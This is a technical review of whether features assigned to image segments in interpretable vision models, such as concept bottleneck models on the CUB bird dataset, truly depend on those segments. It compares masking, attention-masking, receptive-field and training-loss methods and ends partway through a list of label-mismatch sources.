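# Testing whether features trained on image segments respond to those segments

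## What it means for a feature to respond to its segment

A computer vision model turns the pixels of an image into many internal numbers, then turns those into a label, such as the species of a bird. In most models, nobody can tell in advance what any internal number stands for. Some researchers therefore build models that assign each internal feature to one region of the image, such as the bird's wing, its beak, or the whole bird without its background. A person can then check a decision one feature at a time. For example, if the wing feature indicates black, they can look at the wing to see whether it is black.

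The check is useful only if the wing feature depends on the wing, and it may not. Birds with black wings often have black heads too, so a feature that responds to the head will predict the wing color correctly most of the time.

### Segments, backbones and receptive fields

A segment is a designated set of pixels in an image, such as an object, one of its parts, or the background. A mask records the segment as a grid the size of the image, with a 1 at each pixel inside the segment and a 0 everywhere else. An assigned feature is a unit, vector or score in a network, trained or built to represent one segment. If *s* is the pixels of that segment and *r* is all the other pixels, the image is the pair (*s*, *r*) and the feature is a function *f*(*s*, *r*). Most of the difficulty in testing whether a feature responds to its segment arises because *f* can also depend on *r*.

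Few of these models work on raw pixels. Most start from a backbone, a pretrained network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. The usual choice today is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed could compete with the best convolutional networks of the time. The transformer cuts the image into equal square patches and converts each patch into a vector called a patch token. An additional "class token" usually collects a summary of the whole image. All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers. The central operation in each layer is self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted mixture of the contents of all the tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. For example, Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, feeds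 512 by 512 pixel images to DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta, and gets a 32 by 32 grid of tokens with 768 numbers in each.

After self-attention, the token at the position of the wing no longer describes only the wing. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a design for classifying medical images, starts from the premise that a final patch token may hold information from any other patch. Sometimes a token also loses most of its local content. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which some patch tokens of large models lost their local context and came to store information about the whole image.

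The receptive field of a unit is the set of input pixels that can influence it. In a standard vision transformer, this is the entire image from the first self-attention layer on. In a convolutional network, it grows layer by layer, and in the common ResNet18 and ResNet50 it ends up covering most or all of the image, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They compare these networks with BagNet, whose features each depend on a window only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A receptive field is only an upper limit, because a pixel inside it can affect the unit but doesn't have to.

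Designers can compute a feature for one segment by removing the rest of the image before the backbone mixes information between regions (early masking), or by running the backbone on the whole image and averaging only the vectors inside the segment (late masking).

### Probes and concept bottleneck models

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on frozen features to find out what information they contain. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term for classifiers that measure how well a straight boundary separates the classes at a given layer, without changing the network. A successful probe shows that the features contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier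 processing that no later step uses.

Many of the models with assigned features are concept bottleneck models (CBMs). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as a composition *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps the image to a list of named attributes, or concepts, and *f* predicts the class using only that list. A user can overwrite an attribute that looks wrong and see how the class prediction changes. A concept embedding model (CEM) is a variant that represents each attribute by a vector instead of a single score.

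Overwriting an attribute makes sense only if its score measures what its name suggests. Koh and colleagues proposed estimating this from accuracy, writing that low error on the attributes suggests that the model's concepts line up with the true ones. They added in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score well if the validation images share them. A spurious correlation is a link between a label and other image content that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

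### The CUB bird photographs

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has a bounding box and 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. For example, the belly colour group has 15 attributes. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, which makes the dataset especially useful for testing whether a feature responds to its segment.

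Each photograph also has keypoints for 15 parts, each marked as visible or not. *Part-based R-CNNs for Fine-grained Category Detection* (2014) lists them: beak, back, breast, belly, forehead, crown, nape, throat and tail, plus the left and right eye, leg and wing. Five paid annotators clicked on each part, and the dataset gives the median position. Keypoints are not masks, so anyone who needs a wing segment has to construct one. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) takes the pixels within a fixed distance of the part's centre that are closer to that part than to any other. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network that divides the bird into parts.

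The attribute labels come in two versions. The original labels are instance-level, meaning one annotator judged each photograph separately. Koh and colleagues found these noisy and replaced them with class-level labels, which give every image of a species the majority label for that species. They also cut the list from 312 attributes to 112. If most photographs of a crow species are labeled as showing black wings, every photograph of that species gets that label, including one where the wings are out of frame. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two versions agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs.

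Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, a standard training collection, so a pretrained backbone may already have been trained on some of the test images.

### Four claims about one feature

Suppose someone has assigned a feature to the wing and named it "wing colour". The wing also has a shape, a pattern of feathers and a certain lighting, so the segment *s* divides further into the named content *a* (the colour) and everything else in the wing, *b*. The feature becomes *f*(*a*, *b*, *r*). Four different statements about it are easy to confuse.

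- **It predicts its label.** On a set of test images, the feature's value goes with the correct wing colour.
- **It is active at the right place.** A map of the feature's activity or attention over the image peaks on the wing.
- **It is local.** It depends only on pixels inside the segment: *f*(*a*, *b*, *r*) = *f*(*a*, *b*, *r*′) for any two surroundings *r* and *r*′.
- **It is grounded.** It changes when the wing's colour changes, and it does not change when only *b* or *r* does.

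Only grounding counts as responding to the segment in the sense a user cares about. A feature that is grounded under every possible change to the image is also local. Nobody can test every change, so in practice a feature counts as grounded only to a degree and only for the changes tested.

### Accurate and still not grounded

An invented example shows how far accuracy can mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of birds whose wings and heads are each either black or white. The wing and head are the same colour in 950 photographs and different colours in 50. One detector reads only the head, without error, and reports its colour as the wing's. Another reads the wing itself but is wrong 8% of the time, whatever the head looks like.

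| Correct answers on wing colour | 950 matched images | 50 mismatched images | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that reads only the head | 950 | 0 | 950 (95%) |
| Detector that reads the wing | 874 | 46 | 920 (92%) |

Anyone who chooses by accuracy will choose the head detector, which gets every mismatched bird wrong. Its accuracy equals the share of matched images, so it scores higher whenever the wing detector's error rate is above the share of mismatched images, here 5%. More photographs from the same source would not help, since 100,000 of them would give the same 95% and 92%. With equal numbers of matched and mismatched birds, however, the head detector would fall to 50% and the wing detector would stay at 92%. If the collection held no mismatched birds, accuracy could not distinguish a perfect head detector from a perfect wing detector.

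Class-level labels make that last case more likely on CUB. As Saralajew and colleagues observe, a model that recognises the species can get every attribute right by looking up the species in a table, without examining any parts. They also argue that attribute accuracy well above 82% is suspicious, because a model that followed the visible evidence in each photograph would disagree with the class-level labels about as often as the annotators do. The CBM they trained on such labels reached 94.8%, and they describe such a score as "predictive, but not visually grounded". Some of the disagreement is annotator error, so 82% is only an approximate threshold, but 94.8% is well above it.

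Ramachandram's experiments show that accuracy can depend very little on where a feature gets its evidence. The model has twelve part tokens, each an attention-weighted average of the patch features, and each part-specific attribute depends on one of them. Ramachandram trained it with and without a loss term that pulls the centre of each part's attention towards the annotated keypoint. The strongest attention fell within one patch of the keypoint in 70.4% of cases with the term and 8.0% without it. Yet removing the term lowered species accuracy only from 88.9% to 86.4%, and the mean score for ranking images by attribute (the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) from 75.7 to 73.3. A reader who saw only these two measures would have no reason to suspect that, without the term, the model's "throat" attention is nearly always somewhere other than the throat.

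### In the right place and still not grounded

The version with 70.4% may not have solved the problem. In that model, a wing attribute depends on the wing token and no other part token, however the model is trained, and Ramachandram calls this a structural guarantee. The guarantee holds for tokens but not for pixels, because the wing token is an average of DINOv3 patch features, which DINOv3 computed from the full image. Those features may already contain the colour of the head before the attention selects the wing.

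Aniraj and colleagues used late masking to extract features for bird parts from DINOv3, and found that features from the wrong part predicted an attribute almost as well as features from the right one. Information may have moved between the parts' features, but head and wing colours are also correlated in birds, so head colour would predict wing colour even if no information had moved. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison with features that cannot have mixed.

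Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, studied the same problem in background patches. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, they ranked each image's patch tokens by similarity to the class token, which carries the information about what the object is. The top-ranked patches were mostly background. Accuracy did not fall when they deleted these patches from the input image, even in runs where they deleted more than half of all patches, but it dropped sharply when they deleted the lowest-ranked patches instead. They infer that information about the object had spread into the background tokens. A heat map drawn over such tokens therefore shows where each token is in the grid, but not necessarily which part of the image its information came from.

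### Local and still not grounded

Early masking rules out the head altogether. Cut the wing out, put only those pixels through the backbone, and the resulting feature cannot depend on anything else in the photograph. It can still depend on the wrong thing in the wing. Suppose that, in some collection, black wings usually have two pale bars and brown wings have none. A feature that detects bars would then predict "black wing" well, its activity would peak on the wing, and it would be strictly local. Paint the wing brown, leave the bars, and its value would stay where it was. So predicting the label, being active at the right place and being local do not add up to grounding even when all three hold together. (A feature that always has the value zero is local too, for what that is worth.)

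Saralajew and colleagues use "local" more loosely, for BagNet scores that each come from a patch 33 pixels wide. The patch can lie anywhere on the bird. When they trained on class-level labels, the patches behind body, wing and tail attributes lay mostly on the head, which is a good guide to the species. Such a score depends on few pixels, but those pixels are outside its assigned segment, so it is not local by the definition above.

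### The local region of a concept, and why it matters

Raman and colleagues give the most explicit definition of the pixels a concept ought to depend on. For an image *x* with *m* input values and a concept *j*, the local region L*ⱼ*(*x*) is a minimal subset of {1, …, *m*} that suffices to predict the concept completely. For "red fruit", the region contains only pixels of the fruit. It is defined separately for each image, so it moves when the fruit moves. If a concept involves the entire image, the region is the entire image, and no predictor can depend on pixels outside it.

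If wing and head always had the same colour, the head's pixels would also predict the wing's colour completely, and the definition would not exclude them. In their experiments on photographs, Raman and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the regions from annotations, using part positions in CUB and object boxes in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The wing is the right region for wing colour because of what the word "wing" means, which statistics cannot determine. A segment therefore has to be a designated set of pixels rather than whichever set predicts best.

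Raman and colleagues treat respecting local regions as a matter of explanation, and spurious correlations as a problem of generalisation. A model that relies on a spurious correlation may fail on new data where the correlation breaks. If wing and head colours always matched in birds, a wing feature that responded to the head would never make a mistake and would pass any generalisation test. The statement "the model chose this species because of the black wing" would still be false, because the model used the head.

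They support the distinction with an experiment on artificial images. Each image has up to eight positions, with a triangle or a square at each. The shapes are independent, so information from elsewhere in the image does not help a model identify the shape at a given position. The trained models identified every shape correctly, yet deliberately chosen changes to pixels outside a shape's position could still considerably alter the prediction for that shape. Such changes can produce images unlike any in the data, so the result is better evidence that the predictors were not strictly local than that they ordinarily used one shape to identify another. It does show that removing the correlation between shapes from the data is not enough to make a feature local.

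Leakage is a related idea. The term covers both information in a feature that comes from outside its segment and information that goes beyond the content the feature is named for. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why ordinary training permits both. A CBM's training objective requires each component to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not limit what else it contains, so in the worst case a component could encode the entire image. Leakage of either kind does not show whether a score is grounded. For example, a wing vector may carry the head's colour in some of its dimensions, while the wing-colour score computed from it gives those dimensions no weight. A probe on the vector would then find the head's colour, but repainting the head in the photograph would not change the score.

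## Ways to tie a feature to a segment, and what each guarantees

The surest way to keep the head's colour out of a wing feature is to remove the head from the image before the network runs. Other methods keep the whole image and modify the features, the training loss or the gradients. Most of these make a local feature more likely but don't guarantee one.

### Deleting the pixels outside the segment

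*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple form of early masking. A segmentation model first produces a mask for every object in the image and for the background. For each mask, the method paints every pixel outside the mask grey, crops the image to the mask's outline and resizes the crop to the original image size. An image encoder then turns each crop into its own feature vector.

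Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, mask the image without cropping it. They train a segmentation network on the whole-bird outlines that come with CUB, then multiply every colour channel of the photograph by the mask it predicts. The model computes *y* = *g*(*h*(*x* ⊙ *m*)), where *x* is the image, *m* the mask, ⊙ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, *h* the backbone and *g* the classifier. Every pixel outside the bird becomes zero before *h* runs.

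Either way, the backbone receives no colour or texture from outside the segment, but it does receive the outline of the mask. A wing's outline contains some information about the bird's pose, and where a branch covers part of the wing, the outline follows the edge of the branch. Without the crop, the feature can also depend on the segment's size and position.

Early masking guarantees that a feature is strictly local only if the mask is fixed. In that case, no change to the rest of the photograph can alter the feature as long as the wing's pixels stay the same. But if a segmentation network computes the mask from the whole photograph, a change outside the wing can shift the mask and so alter the feature. Tests that change the surroundings should therefore keep the mask fixed.

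The problem is worse when a model learns its masks and its labels together. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) point to earlier work in which the network that selects the region could encode the class in the selection pattern. For example, a selector might keep one patch in the upper left for every gull and one in the lower right for every crow. A second network could then name the species from the patch's position, regardless of what the patch contained. To make this less likely, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues add training losses that favour parts that are coherent and consistent across the dataset.

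Some encoders take the mask as an extra input and leave the image intact. AlphaCLIP, a variant of the image encoder CLIP, takes it as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. Rubinstein and colleagues compared this with grey filling and cropping on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds from CUB pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When they used the true label to choose among the masks, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 89.1% with the extra channel and 96.0% with grey filling. They infer that the background still influences AlphaCLIP somewhat. Part of the gap may come from the encoders themselves, since AlphaCLIP was also less accurate without masks (79.8% against 83.6%).

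### Cutting the attention between patches

In a vision transformer, a designer can leave the pixels alone and block the exchange of information between patches. The 2025 method of Aniraj and colleagues gives each patch *i* a value *sᵢ*, which is 1 if the patch belongs to the selected region and 0 if it does not. Each self-attention layer then computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*D* + *M*) *V*

where *QK*ᵀ holds a match score for every pair of tokens, *D* is the length of the vectors and *V* holds the content to be mixed. The added matrix *M* has the entry −∞ wherever *sᵢ* = 0 or *sⱼ* = 0, and 0 elsewhere. The softmax turns scores into weights by exponentiating them, and the exponential of −∞ is zero, so the selected patches take nothing from the others.

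The mask has to apply in every layer. If one layer were unmasked, wing tokens could take in information from the head, and later layers would pass it on. Patches don't share information before the first layer, because the transformer converts each one into a token separately.

That version separates one region from the rest. In their 2026 paper on leakage between the parts of an object, Aniraj and colleagues extend it to many parts in a single run. They copy the class token, and some auxiliary tokens that belong to no patch, once for each of *K* parts and once for the background. With the tokens sorted by part, *M* has square blocks of zeros along its diagonal and −∞ everywhere else. The wing's class token can therefore attend only to wing patches and the other tokens in its block, and its final vector becomes the wing feature. Backbones without a class token don't fit this scheme easily,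 so the paper gives no early-masking results for SelfPatch and SAM, two of the networks it covers.

An attention mask follows the patch grid, not the exact edge of the wing. In a model with patches 16 pixels wide, a patch on the boundary includes some pixels from the body or the sky. The tokens also keep their position codes, so the feature can depend on the wing's position in the photograph as well as its appearance.

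### Soft, hard and straight-through masks

If no masks are available, a model can learn them. In its first stage, the 2026 model runs a frozen backbone on the whole image and compares each patch feature with a learned prototype for every part. This gives each patch weights that add up to 1, for example 0.90 for wing, 0.07 for head and 0.03 for background. A second transformer then uses these weights to build its attention mask.

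A soft mask uses the weights as they are. This makes training easy, because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, but the patch in the example still contributes a little to the head feature. A hard mask assigns each patch entirely to the part with the largest weight, so the patch contributes only to that part's feature. However, the assignment changes abruptly when a different weight becomes the largest, and ordinary training cannot pass a gradient through that step to the first stage.

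The straight-through estimator combines the two:

*H*ₛₜₑ = SG(*H*ₕₐᵣ𝒹) + (*H*ₛₒբₜ − SG(*H*ₛₒբₜ))

The output is SG(hard) + (soft − SG(soft)), where "hard" and "soft" are the attention outputs under the two kinds of mask. SG, for "stop gradient", leaves a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. If the hard mask gives 2.0 and the soft mask 2.3, the output is 2.0 + (2.3 − 2.3) = 2.0, exactly the hard result. During training, both SG terms count as constants, so the gradient is that of the soft result. This gradient only approximates the output's true gradient, but the approximation affects only how the masks develop and doesn't let information pass between parts.

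It also allows masks to grow. If a hard mask covers only half of a wing, the other half has no effect on the output, so the gradient carries no information about whether including it would help. Training can then shrink the mask but not extend it. The soft result includes the missing half at a low weight, so its gradient indicates whether including more of it would help.

The experiments fit this account. On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues found that hard and soft masks often shrank to the left lung, while straight-through masks covered both lungs. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they scored how well the learned parts agreed with annotated positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Straight-through masks scored 97.5, hard masks 80.3 and soft masks 69.4. The advantage over hard masks was much smaller on birds (73.9 against 71.0).

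The "black wing" score can depend on other parts of the bird even when the wing vector is local. In the 2026 model, a shared layer computes a score *S* for the attribute from every part, and the final score is a weighted sum in which part *k* has the weight exp(*Sₖ*)/Σⱼ exp(*Sⱼ*). If the head vector gives "black wing" a score of 4, the wing vector gives it 2 and there are no other parts, the head gets 88% of the weight. For the attribute to depend on the wing alone, the designer has to connect it only to the wing vector. Ramachandram's model does this, but its part tokens come from features that already mix information from different regions of the image.

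### Averaging features after the backbone has run

Late masking shrinks the mask to the size of the feature grid and averages the backbone's vectors inside it:

*v* = Σᵢ *mᵢzᵢ* / Σᵢ *mᵢ*

*zᵢ* is the feature vector at grid position *i*, and *mᵢ* is the mask's value there. If the wing covers 40 of 196 patches, *v* is the average of 40 vectors. The method takes little compute because the backbone runs only once for any number of segments.

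The mask controls which grid positions enter the average, not which pixels each *zᵢ* depends on, so late masking in a standard vision transformer guarantees nothing about which pixels affect the feature. With a soft mask, positions outside the segment also enter the average with a small weight.

How much late masking helps depends on the backbone. In their 2023 experiments, Aniraj and colleagues trained classifiers on CUB and tested them on the same birds with new backgrounds. With a frozen convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, late masking of the background raised accuracy from 66.0% to 78.0%. With a frozen vision transformer, accuracy was 76.6% with and without the mask. They suggest that convolutional features stay closer to their own place in the image.

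They also tried applying the mask at an earlier stage of the convolutional networks, this time training the backbones too. For the smallest network, accuracy on the new backgrounds was 77.2% with the mask after the last stage, 81.2% with it one stage earlier and 88.0% with it on the image itself. For the largest, moving the mask back one stage raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 79.7%, while masking the image gave 88.2%. These accuracies are indirect evidence of leakage, since a classifier can ignore content that has leaked into its features. The 2026 paper measures leakage directly with probes.

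### Limiting the receptive field

A small receptive field keeps distant pixels out of a feature without a mask. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet from the standard ResNet-50 by replacing many of its 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions. A 3×3 convolution widens the receptive field because it combines each position with its neighbours, while a 1×1 convolution uses a single position and doesn't widen it. Each final feature depends on a window 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, according to how many 3×3 convolutions remain.

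BagNet computes 2,048 numbers for each window, and a linear classifier turns them into evidence for each class. The model averages this evidence over all windows to get the class scores. Because the classifier and the average are both linear, each window's contribution to a class score can be calculated exactly, without a separate method to estimate it. With 33-pixel windows, the correct class was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

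The architecture does not place the window on a particular object, so local evidence for a class can come from something else in the image. Brendel and Bethge found that the strongest windows for "tench", a fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues adapted BagNet to named attributes. Their model gives each attribute its own feature vector at every position, compares it with a learned vector for that attribute and keeps the highest similarity in the image as the score. They could therefore trace each score to one window, and they found that their wing scores often came from the head. In their view, designs that rely instead on training losses or segmentation models encourage locality but don't guarantee it.

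Their guarantee limits the size of the window but doesn't tie the score to the segment. The score is the highest value over the whole image, so it still depends on the surroundings and can change whenever a better match appears anywhere. A designer could allow only windows centred on the wing, so that the score depends only on the wing and a 16-pixel margin, which is how far a 33-pixel window centred on the wing's edge reaches beyond it.

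### Penalising attention to the wrong region

Training can also discourage a network from using the outside of a segment while leaving its architecture unchanged. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, start from a trained vision transformer and a method that estimates how much each image region contributed to a prediction. This gives a relevance map *R* with values from 0 to 1. With *S* as the mask of the object and *S̄* as the mask of the background, they add two penalties:

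- *L* = MSE(*R* ⊙ *S̄*, 0), which pushes relevance outside the object towards 0
- *L*(object) = MSE(*R* ⊙ *S*, 1), which pushes relevance inside it towards 1

MSE is the mean squared difference. The background penalty has a weight of 2 and the object penalty only 0.3, so that the model can still focus on a distinctive detail of the object. Another term rewards confidence in the class the model already predicts. The training set has only three images from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and the masks can come from people or an automatic method.

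On ObjectNet, a test set of objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints, accuracy rose by an average of 5 percentage points across the models tested, while accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly. Two older methods, GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons, penalise the gradient of the output with respect to background pixels. They raised the standard base model's ObjectNet accuracy from 35.1% to 36.7% and 38.1% respectively, while the new method raised it to 42.2%.

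Background pixels still enter the network despite these penalties, which act on an estimate of relevance and only for the training images. When Chefer and colleagues left out the confidence term, the relevance maps came to resemble the object masks while accuracy collapsed, so a map can look right even when the model has stopped recognising objects. A penalty on gradients also doesn't guarantee how the model will respond when the whole background is replaced, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to a pixel.

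### Letting the network choose its own mask

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) needs no annotated masks. It adds a small network to each of several stages of a convolutional backbone, and each network outputs a grid of zeros and ones. Multiplying the stage's features by this grid removes the features at positions marked 0. The model then enlarges the remaining features from later stages, adds them to those from earlier stages and classifies the sum.

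By default, the masks learn from the classification loss alone. For datasets with misleading backgrounds, an optional penalty (*r* − *τ*)² limits the share of positions left on, *r*, by pushing it towards a target, *τ*, that falls during training from 100% to, for example, 35% or 25%. Alshami and colleagues expect a network with so few positions to keep the features that generalise best, which they take to be those on the object.

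That is a hypothesis about training, and it can fail. If the background predicts the label in every training image, the classification loss does not favor the bird over the background. The masks also act on features with large receptive fields, so an unmasked position over the bird may contain information from the water behind it. AIM shows which grid positions the classifier used, but it doesn't tie any of its features to a designated segment.

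### Slots

Object-centric learning tries to represent each object in a scene by its own vector, called a slot. The best-known method comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and the slots start as random vectors. The method computes a match score *Mᵢⱼ* between each feature vector *i* and each slot *j*, and converts the scores into shares:

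*aᵢⱼ* = exp(*Mᵢⱼ*) / Σₗ exp(*Mᵢₗ*)

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so each feature vector's shares add up to 1. A larger share for one slot leaves less for the others, and this competition pushes the slots towards different objects. A small recurrent network then updates each slot using a weighted average of the features. This cycle runs three times in the paper's experiments. In the version that learns without labels, a decoder turns each slot into a partial picture with its own transparency mask, and the training loss compares the combined picture with the original image.

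The shares are never exactly zero, and the method adds a small constant to each for numerical stability, so every slot receives some input from every position. The convolutional features may also already mix information from different positions before the slots compete. The slots are interchangeable too. A slot that represents a cube in one image may represent a sphere in the next, so slots must be matched to segments before any of them counts as an assigned feature.

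On simple rendered scenes, the slots grouped the pixels of each object almost perfectly, but results are worse in harder cases. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that two later slot methods often split one object across several slots. Rubinstein and colleagues compared slot methods with segmentation models on Movi-E, a set of synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects. The average overlap between true and predicted masks was 29.9% for the best slot method and 63.8% for a segmentation model trained on 151,000 images. If a segmentation model is available, early masking therefore provides better masks than slots do, and a guarantee that slots lack.

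### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, assign parts of a network by controlling which training examples can update them. For each example, the user supplies a mask over some of the network's activations. The network computes

mask × activation + (1 − mask) × SG(activation)

with the same stop-gradient operator as in the straight-through estimator. The value equals the activation whatever the mask, so the forward pass does not change. The gradient gets through only where the mask is 1.

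Their first test uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Gradients from images of the digits 0–4 pass only through the first 16 numbers, and gradients from images of 5–9 only through the last 16. To check the split, Cloud and colleagues train two more decoders to rebuild all ten digits, each from one half of the encoding. Training these decoders does not change the encoder. The decoder given the second half had an average error per pixel of 0.08 on the digits 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4, for which it produced nearly the same image every time.

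Routing did not achieve this alone. The training loss also included an L1 penalty, which pushes the numbers in the encoding towards zero, and a penalty on correlations between the halves. An encoder trained only on 5–9, with neither routing nor penalties, kept enough information for a decoder to rebuild 0–4 with an error of 0.08, so keeping a class of examples out of training does not stop their content from passing through a network. With an L1 penalty, the error on 0–4 rose to 0.27. The penalties were not enough without routing either, since the error was 0.13 for both groups when all the digits trained the whole encoding.

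The check with half an encoding works like a probe. A low error proves that the information is there, but a high error shows only that this three-layer decoder failed to recover it.

The method assigns each half of the encoding to digit classes rather than image regions, and each half still receives the entire image. A designer could adapt it to birds by letting only the wing labels update a group of "wing" units. Those units would still receive the head's pixels, and where heads and wings match in colour, training on the wing labels would reinforce the units' response to the head.

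### Which methods guarantee locality

Locality in this table refers to pixels, not to positions in a feature grid.

| Method | Where it acts | What the feature can still depend on | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey filling or zeroing, with or without a crop | Input pixels | The segment and the mask's outline | Guaranteed for a given mask |
| Attention mask, hard or straight-through | Every self-attention layer | Patches in the mask, their positions and the mask's outline | Guaranteed for a given mask, to the nearest patch |
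| Attention mask, soft | Every self-attention layer | All patches, some of them weakly | Only encouraged |
| Mask as an additional input channel | Input, with no pixels removed | The whole image | Only encouraged |
| Late masking | Features after the backbone | The receptive fields of the averaged positions | Only encouraged; no limit in a standard vision transformer |
| BagNet | Convolutions | Windows 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, anywhere in the image | Guaranteed for each window, not for a segment |
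| Relevance or gradient penalty | Training loss | The whole image | Only encouraged |
| AIM | Feature maps at several stages | The receptive fields of the positions left on | Only encouraged, with no designated segment |
| Slot Attention | Features after the backbone | All positions, some of them weakly | Only encouraged, with no designated segment |
| Gradient routing | Gradients during training | The whole image | Neither; the published image experiments assign by class |

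## How content from elsewhere in the image gets into a feature

A wing feature picks up the colour of the head when the head helps to predict the wing's label and information from the head's pixels can reach the feature. How much the head helps depends on how attributes correlate and how people label the images. Whether the information can reach the feature depends on the network's design, and the training loss affects how much the feature relies on it. Saralajew and colleagues varied several of these factors within one model, and their audit is the main evidence on how much each one contributes.

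### Correlated attributes

The head detector in the earlier example used a single correlated attribute. Raman and colleagues consider many at once. Suppose a model already predicts some attributes perfectly, such as the colours of the crown, back and tail, and the attribute in question is "black wing". Their Theorem 6.1 states that there is a predictor for "black wing" that uses only the known attributes and has an error rate ε of at most

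ε ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

The predictor consists of rules such as "if the crown is black, predict a black wing". In general, a rule has the form "if known attribute *i* has the value *r*, predict the value *q*", where each value is 1 (present) or 0 (absent). The symbols in the bound describe these rules:

- *s* is the number of rules.
- α is a limit on how often a rule is wrong when it applies. If *cᵢ* is the true value of the known attribute and *cⱼ* that of the attribute to be predicted, every rule satisfies P(*cⱼ* = *q* | *cᵢ* = *r*) ≥ 1 − α.
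- β is the minimum share of images to which each rule applies, so P(*cᵢ* = *r*) ≥ β.

The proof builds a predictor that goes through the rules in order, uses the first one that applies, and guesses "absent" if none does. The rules it uses contribute at most α to its error. The chance that no rule applies is at most (1 − β)ˢ, and the proof counts all of those cases as errors.

With five rules that each apply to half the images and are wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 0.081. A "black wing" score could therefore be right about 92% of the time without any information from the wing. If the model predicts the known attributes with an error of up to δ, Raman and colleagues add δ to the bound.

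The figure of 0.081 is optimistic for real birds. The proof multiplies the chances that each rule fails to apply, which is valid only if the known attributes are independent. It also assumes that a rule is as reliable on images that earlier rules don't cover as it is overall. The theorem omits both conditions, and the bound can fail without them. Suppose the five known attributes always occur together, in half of the images, and that wings are black in 95% of those images and in 50% of the rest. All five rules then apply to the same images, and the best possible predictor is wrong 27.5% of the time (half of 5% plus half of 50%). The colours of a bird's crown, nape and throat are probably correlated in this way, so five rules may predict little better than one or two.

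The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists, and training might find a different one. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested what training finds with artificial images that each showed three playing cards. The attributes were the cards and the classes were poker hands. In two versions of the dataset, any of the 52 cards could appear, in many combinations. The third version had only six hands, each with a fixed set of three cards, and used only 11 different cards in total. The two and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together.

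All the models identified the cards with more than 99.9% accuracy. Furby and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, to estimate how much of the evidence for each card came from the card itself. An even split would give each card a third. In the two varied versions, most cards received 70–80% of the positive relevance for their own score. In the version with fixed hands, most received much less. The clearest exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two hands with different cards. The four of diamonds also appeared in two different hands but was not an exception, so appearing with different cards helped but was not enough.

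Every card label was correct, so mislabelling can't explain the result. The relevance maps are only estimates, but they fit the theorem. If two cards always appear together, a model can predict the label of either card from the other without error, so the training loss does not favour using the right card.

Raman and colleagues also tested variety on photographs, by training models on 25% to 100% of the attribute combinations in CUB and COCO. With more combinations, an attribute's score varied less across images with the same true value for that attribute. However, they removed combinations by removing the images that showed them, so the models trained on fewer combinations also had less data.

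### Labels that follow the species

Class-level labels create a much stronger correlation than exists in nature, because anything that identifies the species predicts every label perfectly. A bird's head is often enough to identify its species.

Hesitant annotators explain little of the mismatch between these labels and the instance-level ones. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the image–attribute pairs for which the annotator was fully certain, about 55% of the total, agreement rose only from about 82% to about 84%. They give three sources for the mismatch:

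- **Visibility.** The part may be hidden or out of frame.
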